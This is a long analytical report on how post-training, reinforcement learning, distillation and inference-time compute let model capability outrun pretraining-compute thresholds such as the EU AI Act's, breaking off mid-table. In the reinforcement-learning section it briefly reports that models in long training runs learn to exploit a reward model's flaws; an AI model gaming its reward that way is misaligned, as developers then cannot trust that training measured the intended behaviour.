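# Post-training, reinforcement learning and inference-time compute as gaps in pretraining-compute thresholds

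## What a training-compute threshold counts and why pretraining stood for capability

A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which training an AI model brings legal duties or is prohibited. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, no longer in force, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP. Such limits use training compute because nobody can test a model before it exists, but its developer knows roughly how much computation will go into it, and for years more computation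 meant a more capable model.

That reasoning worked best while one stage of training, called pretraining, used nearly all the computation. Developers now get much of their improvement elsewhere.

### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training changes the weights a little after each batch of examples so that the predictions improve.

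The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes six stages of development, from collecting data to updating a released product. Three kinds of work account for most of the computation. In pretraining, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples to produce a "base model" with broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they train the base model further. They may fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks, and it does not change the model's weights.

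During inference, a "reasoning" model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, so each answer takes more computation. People usually use a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working. The stages also overlap in practice. Developers alternate between post-training and testing, and they often keep fine-tuning a model after its release, so training is often not a single event.

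### Six FLOP to train, two to run

Two rules of thumb turn the size of a model into an amount of computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derive both. To process one token, the network multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token. Engineers call this the forward pass, and inference requires nothing else. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change to reduce the error and costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or 4N. So:

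- training on D tokens costs about 6 × N × D FLOP;
- generating T tokens costs about 2 × N × T FLOP.

The European Commission's guidelines, as reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 3.8 billion × 1,000, or 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP, about ten billion times less. But once the model has written about ten trillion tokens, three times as many as it trained on, its use has taken as much compute as its training. The factor of three holds for a model of any size, because training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token and writing takes two.

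Both rules leave out a term that grows with the length of the text the model is processing. Kaplan and colleagues dropped it because their texts were only 1,024 tokens long. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) restates the rules with the term included. For a network of the standard shape whose layers are 4,000 numbers wide, the missing term equals 2N at about 48,000 tokens, so the simple rule understates the compute used in very long reasoning.

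### Why regulators chose training compute

The scientific case for treating pretraining compute as a proxy for capability rests on scaling laws, the regular relation between a model's training compute and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that when compute was allocated well, the loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. This reduction is small, but some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and developers came to rely on them to forecast the loss of a large run from small ones.

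*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence of the approach, argues that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. All three correlations are loose. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, at least for a while, and some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as loss fell gradually. Risk also depends on who has the model and how well society can absorb an attack. Heim and Koessler therefore accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but they defend it because the better proxies are much harder to measure and none is available early enough to serve as a first filter.

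Compute thresholds have considerable practical advantages. A developer can calculate 6 × N × D from its plans before the run starts. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the main reason to limit FLOP instead of capability, because tests can establish what a model is capable of only after training, when it may be too late to contain it. Outsiders can also check the figure. An Nvidia A100 chip performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week, so a cloud company that knows how many chips a customer used, for how long and how heavily, can estimate the size of the run without looking at the model or its data. Training also costs more as compute increases. Heim and Koessler put the chip time for a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million and for 10^26 at about $70 million, assuming what they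 call an optimistic rental price, so a high threshold exempts small firms and universities. And a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model, provided that its methods stay the same.

The European Commission seems to have reasoned similarly when it defined a general-purpose model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, it chose a single compute figure, which developers can estimate, instead of a list of tasks or capabilities.

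How much it matters that compute is a loose proxy for capability depends on what the threshold triggers. Heim and Koessler want it to trigger notification and testing, and want the test results to determine which precautions follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Under the EU AI Act, the authorities can correct a miss by classifying a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. But if a ban consists only of a compute figure, any model below it is lawful, whatever it can do. A prohibition therefore needs compute to track capability much more closely than a reporting duty does, and MIRI's draft tries to keep the two closely matched by also restricting research on better algorithms.

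### The condition that made pretraining a fair stand-in

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's total training compute, according to a 2025 article by the research organisation Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind. It therefore hardly mattered whether a regulator counted the rest.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of, excluding one small robotics model, was about 14 per cent. Scaling laws described only pretraining, so they saw no empirical basis for adding fine-tuning compute to the total. They also argued that, since many firms fine-tune the same base model many times, recounting each time would burden everyone for little gain in accuracy. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025),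 a later study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimated that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1 per cent of the 3.8 × 10^25 used for pretraining.

Post-training could add substantially to a model's capability even when it used a small share of the compute. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that it could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They proposed allowing for this indirectly, when choosing where to set the threshold. That works if post-training improves every leading model by about the same factor, because pretraining compute then still ranks the models correctly and the regulator can build the factor into the threshold. It stops working once developers differ widely in how much they do after pretraining, or once the factor keeps growing.

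Both now look likely. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek put about 20 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 into post-training, and say they probably would not have predicted such a shift a year earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and inference-time compute.

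### The gap, in three parts

An inspector who knows only a system's declared training compute, and assumes that all of it went into ordinary pretraining, would expect a certain level of capability. The gap is the difference between that level and the capability of the system as people use it, with its post-training, scaffold and inference-time compute. If a system declared at 10^24 FLOP performs some tasks as well as one produced by pretraining alone with 10^25 FLOP, the gap on those tasks is a factor of ten. The gap has three sources, and each needs a different remedy.

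Uncounted compute is computation that developers use to make a model but leave out of the declared figure. Epoch AI lists training a larger "teacher" model from which a smaller one learns, generating artificial training text, and building reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating artificial text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and, Erben and colleagues estimate, only about 10^11 to train on that move. Counting only the training step would have missed over 99 per cent of this compute. More complete accounting can in principle close this part of the gap.

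A training-compute total includes high-yield training, but that training adds more capability per FLOP than pretraining does. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. The additional training likely used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so even an accurate total would understate the gain. Epoch AI judges that the same compute used for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. The comparison is suggestive rather than exact, because OpenAI has not published the compute used or said which model o1-high was built on. O1-high also reasons for longer when it answers, so part of the gain comes from inference-time compute rather than training. To correct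 for the difference in yield, a regulator would have to weight some FLOP more heavily than others, and Epoch AI finds too little evidence to say by how much.

Training-free gains come from using the same weights more effectively. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, separate the effects of more inference compute, of scaffolds and tools, and of restricted assets such as classified data. They also include fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, but it changes the weights, so this report groups it with high-yield training. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers and reasons at length. It also finds no existing threshold regime that attaches a duty to inference. Counting and weighting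 training compute more carefully would not capture these gains.

Errors in measuring a run's FLOP are a separate and smaller problem. Erben and colleagues report that estimates from model size and estimates from hardware use differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. MIRI cites an estimate that general progress in algorithms cuts the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. This is also a separate problem, because it reduces the compute needed for pretraining itself, and a regulator could respond by lowering the threshold periodically.

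### Compute-equivalent gain

To say how large the gap is, one needs a common unit for techniques as different as a calculator tool and a new training method. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. Its calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and record its score on a benchmark.
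2. Apply the technique to a model trained with the same compute and record the higher score.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one of their cases, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 candidate solutions to each school-level mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned copy of it, the verifier, picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. The pair beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier. By their estimate, the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was above 26. The fine-tuning used about 0.05 per cent of the original training compute, and each problem took about 200 times the usual inference compute.

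Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and inferred most values, often only as lower bounds, from others' papers on models up to the GPT-4 generation. The estimates therefore show that cheap techniques could greatly improve models in 2023, but they do not measure how much current techniques do.

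The unit also has limits that better data would not remove. The gain from a technique varies by task. When Google researchers fine-tuned a model on carefully cleaned scientific text, the gain was above 67 on two hard benchmarks and below 9 on two easier ones. The gain also varies by base model. Prompting a model to reason step by step helps large models more than small ones, so a value measured at one scale may not hold at another. A very high value may mean only that extra pretraining does little for that task, and the ratio has no meaning for tasks that no bare model can do, such as browsing the web. One also can't simply multiply the gains of several techniques, since Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when developers stack them. A regulator who divided a threshold by 20 to allow for post-training would therefore set it too high for some dangerous tasks and needlessly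 low for others.

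## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning after pretraining

Post-training changes a model's weights, so a regulator could in principle add its compute to the declared total. But a FLOP of post-training can add far more capability than a FLOP of pretraining. The most important method is reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers have used it since 2024 to turn ordinary language models into reasoning models. Fine-tuning on chosen examples usually takes even less compute than RL, and developers often combine the two.

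### One step of reinforcement learning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually full account of the procedure. The company took a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it by RL alone into a model called R1-Zero. Each step runs like this:

1. The training software picks 32 questions, in fields such as mathematics, coding and logic.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt, or rollout, contains a stretch of reasoning and a final answer.
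3. A program scores the rollouts. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution and runs code against a set of tests. A rollout also earns credit for keeping to the required format.
4. The software compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the rollout's "advantage".
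5. An update changes the weights so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become likelier and the tokens in the others less likely. The method limits how far one update can shift these probabilities, and it penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time, so it depends on the quality of the pretrained model.

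DeepSeek did not show R1-Zero worked solutions during reinforcement learning, but the model's answers still grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek chose not to use a trained reward model for reasoning problems because, in long runs, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's flaws, and retraining the reward model takes more compute.

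### Where the compute goes

The same two rules of thumb for FLOP apply here. Generating a token takes about 2N and training on it about 6N, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token. For DeepSeek-V3, N is 37 billion, because the model activates only that many of its 671 billion parameters at a time. The cost appendix of *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a paper on benchmark design, describes the simplest case, in which the model generates K rollouts of G tokens each and then trains on all of them. That takes about 8NKG FLOP, a quarter of it for generation. The penalty for drifting adds roughly another 2N per token, because the reference copy has to process every rollout.

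Generation uses more compute than training when developers discard more than two-thirds of the rollouts. If they train on a fraction f of the tokens, each generated token requires 2N + 6fN FLOP on average, and generation's share is 1/(1 + 3f). That share is half when they keep one rollout in three and 77 per cent when they keep one in ten. Groups in which every rollout scores the same provide no training signal, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, filter them out. For a later fine-tuning set, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. A count of training tokens alone would miss most of the compute in a run with heavy filtering.

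Generating rollouts takes most of the chip time even when developers discard little of the output, because a model has to write tokens one after another, while an update can process all the tokens of a finished rollout at once. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the full development of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generating them took about eight times as long as the matching updates and used 87 per cent of the energy of the model's own post-training. The chips that performed the updates were idle about three-quarters of the time. Rollouts are also hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because answering users is the same operation.

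A limit set in FLOP can therefore treat a run as tiny when a limit set in chip-hours would not, as the Olmo run shows. Its updates covered 18.7 billion tokens, which comes to 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP at 6N per token, and generating those tokens took another 1.2 × 10^21. The stage used 96,561 GPU-hours. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the chips could have performed about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, some 70 times the total implied by the token count. Some of the difference may come from rollouts that were never used in an update, and a little from another training stage included in the GPU-hours, but most of it probably reflects slow generation and waiting.

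Scoring can also take a lot of compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts it separately from generation and updates, because scoring may take most of the compute in a recipe that uses a model as the judge.

### What R1-Zero and o1 gained

DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. The score reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek sampled many answers to each question and scored the most common one. Both the score and the length of the answers jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Epoch AI gives a rise from 10 to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps. Its final score matches an earlier version of DeepSeek's paper, from which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025)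 quotes 15.6 and 71.0 per cent, but its starting score matches neither version.

The published figures also contradict Epoch AI's statement that this RL took a fifth as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute. The finished model, R1, needed further stages that brought the total to 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the base model cost about $6 million, so post-training added about 5 per cent to the cost. DeepSeek left these figures out of the first version of its paper, which may explain why outside estimates, including the 20 per cent that Erben and colleagues cite, were several times too high.

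The run's settings also give an upper estimate in FLOP. R1-Zero produced 512 rollouts a step. If every rollout had reached the length limit, the model would have written 2.1 × 10^11 tokens, and at 8N per token the run would have taken about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The real figure is probably several times lower, because DeepSeek describes reasoning of hundreds to thousands of tokens. The run, which raised the AIME score fivefold, would fit under a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training and add at most 6 per cent to a total of 10^24.

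The starting score of 15.6 per cent belongs to a raw base model, which makes the gain look larger than it would to a user. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that the company had made from the same base, already scored 39.2 per cent. A comparison of that model with the finished R1 also shows how unevenly the improvement fell:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
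| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1134 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software (%) | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| SimpleQA, little-known facts (%) | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval, following format instructions (%) | 86.1 | 83.3 |

The largest gains came on the kinds of problems DeepSeek used for training. DeepSeek attributes the small gain in software engineering to a shortage of RL problems of that type, and it expected the next version to do better. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on which problems a developer has turned into checkable exercises, and a compute figure doesn't show that.

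OpenAI's o1 gives a similar result, but the evidence is weaker because it is only a guess that o1 and GPT-4o share a base model. DeepSeek's comparison lists GPT-4o at 49.9 per cent and o1 at 75.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a gain of about 26 points, and these scores are close to Epoch AI's. The two DeepSeek models do share a base, and the gain between them on the same test was 12 points, from a higher starting score. None of these comparisons gives a compute-equivalent gain, because nobody has reported how DeepSeek-V3 would have scored with ten or a hundred times the pretraining.

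### How much of training is now reinforcement learning

Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Even tenfold every five months is about 250-fold a year, so RL compute could keep growing that fast only while it was a small part of total training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that RL compute increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. In a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, RL compute appears about as large as pretraining compute. If that is right, declaring only pretraining compute would have left out about half of the model's training compute.

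The leading companies do not publish how they split compute between pretraining and post-training, so the best measured figures come from open models. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 1.12 million GPU-hours before its reasoning version branched off, and that version took another 97,000, or 9 per cent as much. Morrison and colleagues count a round of fine-tuning on reasoning examples and some late training on curated data as part of the shared base. Pretraining in the narrow sense took about 1.05 million hours, and everything after it took about 16 per cent as much. This agrees with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calls post-training "moderately compute-intensive". After all the earlier fine-tuning, RL added 5 to 6 points on tests of complex reasoning and 8 to 13 on following instructions, far less than R1-Zero gained from a raw base model.

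Experiments and failed runs made up 82 per cent of the 8.34 million GPU-hours that went into Olmo 3, and more than 90 per cent of the RL compute. With them included, RL accounted for 17 per cent of the project's compute. A threshold on single runs would count none of this experimental work, though developers use it to find a training recipe that works.

The best share of training compute to spend on RL is still an open question. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied it with chess, which let them vary both pretraining and RL. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then ran RL on puzzles with one right solution. On small budgets, nearly all the compute belonged in pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, in one model from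 5 to 32 per cent. A formula fitted to all the runs gives a best share of about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model and 28 per cent for a 680-million-parameter one. Even the largest budget to which they extended the formula, 10^21 FLOP, is a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) derives the best split for a simplified mathematical model. In that model the RL share also rises at first but then falls, and pretraining always takes the largest share. A regulator cannot predict from either result what share commercial developers will settle on.

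### Toby Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL adds little capability for its compute, and that its main effect is to let models reason for longer. He started from two charts that OpenAI released with o1, which plot the AIME score against RL training compute and inference compute on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33 to 66. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL would need 10,000 times the compute to go from 20 to 80. A later chart for o3 is consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

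Ord then compared the effects of scaling RL and pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that a thousandfold increase in inference compute has about the same effect as a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which was roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the same step would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. The early increases were feasible because RL started from almost nothing. Going from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute raises the total by less than a tenth, but once RL matches pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

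Ord bases the claim about longer reasoning on a comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the earlier model he took to be its base. The reasoning model scored 34 points higher on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Ord attributes 6 of those points to better answers at the same length and the other 28 to reasoning up to 30 times as long. By the same method, longer reasoning accounted for 63 per cent of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92 per cent on a set of mock AIME problems. The jump in R1-Zero's score when DeepSeek raised the length limit also supports the claim.

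Published scaling studies support part of this. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematical problems. They found that the pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve in RL compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half. Progress on a fixed set of problems therefore slows as the score nears A, and eventually stops. Most of the chess runs covered only the early part of such a curve, before it levels off. In that part, each tenfold increase in RL compute added roughly the same number of points, as in Ord's reading of the OpenAI charts.

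The studies give much less support to a fixed exchange rate between RL and pretraining. Khatri and colleagues found that the ceiling depends on the recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer alone raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. Shen and colleagues found that the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute grew with the amount of pretraining data, so RL should produce larger gains on a strong base model than on a weak one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs and then continued the runs to step 350. A model trained only on mathematics kept improving at a steady rate per tenfold increase in compute, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. The forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. An exchange rate read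 from one company's AIME charts may therefore not hold for another base model, recipe or subject.

Ord also notes that RL learns little from each rollout. A right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit of information for thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining provides a signal at every token. This could explain why RL starts out inefficient, but not why its slope is shallow. A constant inefficiency, even a factor of 10,000, shifts a line sideways on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope would differ only if returns worsened during training.

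Ord agrees that RL teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning, so the 28 points come from RL and longer reasoning together, and a base model that merely wrote 30 times as much might not gain them. For a compute threshold, this may be the most important part of his argument. If he is right, a developer needs only a modest amount of RL to unlock a gain that mostly uses compute later, each time someone uses the model. A training-compute total would include the RL but not that later compute.

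### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL lets a model do anything its base model could not. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL-trained models beat their base models on a single attempt, but base models match or overtake them when both get many attempts. On this view, RL makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but adds no new ones. But Liu and colleagues found the same year that longer RL training widened the range of problems a model could solve.

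Pass@k can make an ability look more available than it is. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is 64 per cent, so the model can mostly solve the problem as measured by pass@1024. But its user would have to pick the right answer out of about a thousand wrong ones. RL that raises p to one in two adds no new ability by this measure, but it cuts the expected number of attempts from a thousand to two.

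Cheng and colleagues tried to reconcile the findings by training two base models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, with RL on 48,000 mathematical problems. On mathematics, RL most often raised the score on one attempt and lowered it on 1,024, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base models rarely solve, RL raised the Qwen model's score from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent on 1,024. They also sorted the solutions to 240 questions by method. RL reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question.

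That last figure does not prove that RL created new methods, since a method absent from 16 samples might appear in a thousand. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can widen or narrow the range of solved problems just by changing how often a model picks strategies it already has. The chess experiments are open to similar doubt. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that already had a high probability. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the top three and sometimes reinforced a wrong move. But a move with a probability of 4 per cent has an even chance of appearing at least once in 17 attempts, so "nearly absent" includes moves that the earlier model could find in a modest number of attempts.

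If RL only brings out what a base model can already do, a limit on pretraining still caps the model's abilities, though at a higher level than the base model's ordinary scores suggest. A regulator could allow for the difference with a fixed margin, estimated on checkable tasks by giving the base model a very large number of attempts. If RL adds abilities, the margin has to grow with RL compute, and a limit on pretraining will not cap the model's abilities unless RL is limited too.

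The evidence so far fits the first answer better, at least for the modest amounts of RL that researchers outside the leading companies can afford. Shen and colleagues found that models' loss at the end of pretraining almost perfectly predicted how they ranked after RL, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.99. A 1-billion-parameter model they trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. A tighter pretraining limit would therefore also restrict what RL can achieve. It would do little about existing base models, because a developer can bring out their unused ability with a few per cent more compute. None of these studies tests RL at the scale that xAI's chart implies, where new abilities would be most likely to appear.

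### Fine-tuning on chosen examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate finished examples, so it needs no rollouts and takes 6N FLOP per token. Between two rounds of RL, DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on about 800,000 examples that averaged 5,355 tokens. Two to three passes over them took about 2 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Making the examples took 5,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek later used the same set to train much smaller models to reason well, which is a form of distillation. A small curated set takes much less compute. Training a model with 32 billion parameters for three passes on 1,000 mathematical solutions, each as long as the average mathematical solution in DeepSeek's set, takes 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly 300,000 times less than a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

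Small fine-tuning datasets can change how a model works without teaching it much new material. R1-Zero's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so DeepSeek began training R1 on a few thousand examples of clear, conversational reasoning. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned some models on correct moves alone and others on the same puzzles with the reasoning written out. Training on moves alone improved single-attempt scores at every model size. At larger sizes, however, the models trained on the reasoning found more correct solutions in 16 attempts, especially on hard puzzles, which gave RL more correct solutions to reinforce. Models with more pretraining also still performed better after fine-tuning.

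Fine-tuning tends to narrow a model's abilities more than RL does. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their two base models on 40,000 mathematical solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. The Qwen model also got worse in many areas, but it beat the RL-trained versions on GPQA Diamond. Their explanation is that RL strengthens any strategy that reaches a right answer, while fine-tuning strengthens only those in the examples. The examples suited the Qwen model better because another Qwen model had written them.

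The few measurements of compute-equivalent gains from fine-tuning are old. Those in the survey by Davidson and colleagues predate reasoning models, and newer studies report scores without estimating how much pretraining would have achieved the same results. The gains are also narrow, which creates a further problem for regulators. A developer who wants one dangerous skill can accept losses in all others, so the model's average score might fall even as that skill improves.

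## Distillation and training on another model's output

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. DeepSeek did this with six smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had pretrained, using the fine-tuning examples it had made for R1. Companies distil mainly to get models that are cheap to run. Distillation weakens a compute threshold because the student gains abilities that took a lot of compute to create, though its own training run is small.

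### What the student learns from

In the classic form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, but a pretraining text shows only the one token that actually came next. A teacher supplies the whole distribution. At each position in the text, training reduces

−Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula with a probability of 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all the others, so the student learns nothing about near misses. To match probabilities, a developer needs the teacher's numerical outputs (its "logits"), and normally both models have to divide text into tokens in the same way. In practice the developer usually owns the teacher or has its weights. An early example that Epoch AI cites is DistilBERT,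 which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the compute that had gone into training the teacher. Meta trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models in a similar way from a larger one called Behemoth.

A developer can also have the teacher write training text, called synthetic data, and train the student on it. The text may be short answers, reasoning traces (the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers), or exercises and explanations for pretraining. This method requires no access to the teacher's internals, so any customer who can send the teacher questions can use it. The teacher's owner can make the method harder to use by hiding the traces and showing customers only the answers.

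The teacher can instead grade the student's own attempts, and the grades serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Text access is enough for this too. To train R1 to be helpful, DeepSeek had its chat model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers to the same request, four times per pair and in random order. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference and trained a reward model on them. A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities gets much more detailed feedback, because the teacher can grade every token of an attempt rather than only the whole.

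### Three costs

Distillation uses compute for training the teacher, for running the teacher to produce probabilities, text or grades, and for training the student. Epoch AI finds that policies typically count only the last. For the 32-billion-parameter student of R1, the three costs were roughly these:

- **Training the teacher.** The ratio that Khatri and colleagues give implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours for pretraining DeepSeek-V3. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning added a few per cent.
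- **Generating the examples.** The set came to 4.3 billion tokens. At two FLOP per active parameter, writing them took 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, plus whatever went into answers that DeepSeek threw away.
- **Training the student.** Two to three passes over the examples took between 1.7 and 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The student's run therefore used less than a thousandth as much compute as the teacher's. The run for the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, took about 10^20 FLOP, or about 30,000 times less than the teacher's. According to Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), MIRI's draft treaty would require developers to declare training runs above 10^22 FLOP and would forbid post-training runs above 10^23. All six of DeepSeek's distillations fall below both limits if each is counted as a separate run. Each student also started from a base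 model that had already been pretrained. A rule that counts all the compute used to train a model's weights would include that pretraining, but it would still exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

### What the students of R1 gained

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the results alongside those of the teacher, three smaller students and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All figures are percentages of problems solved in one attempt.

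| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
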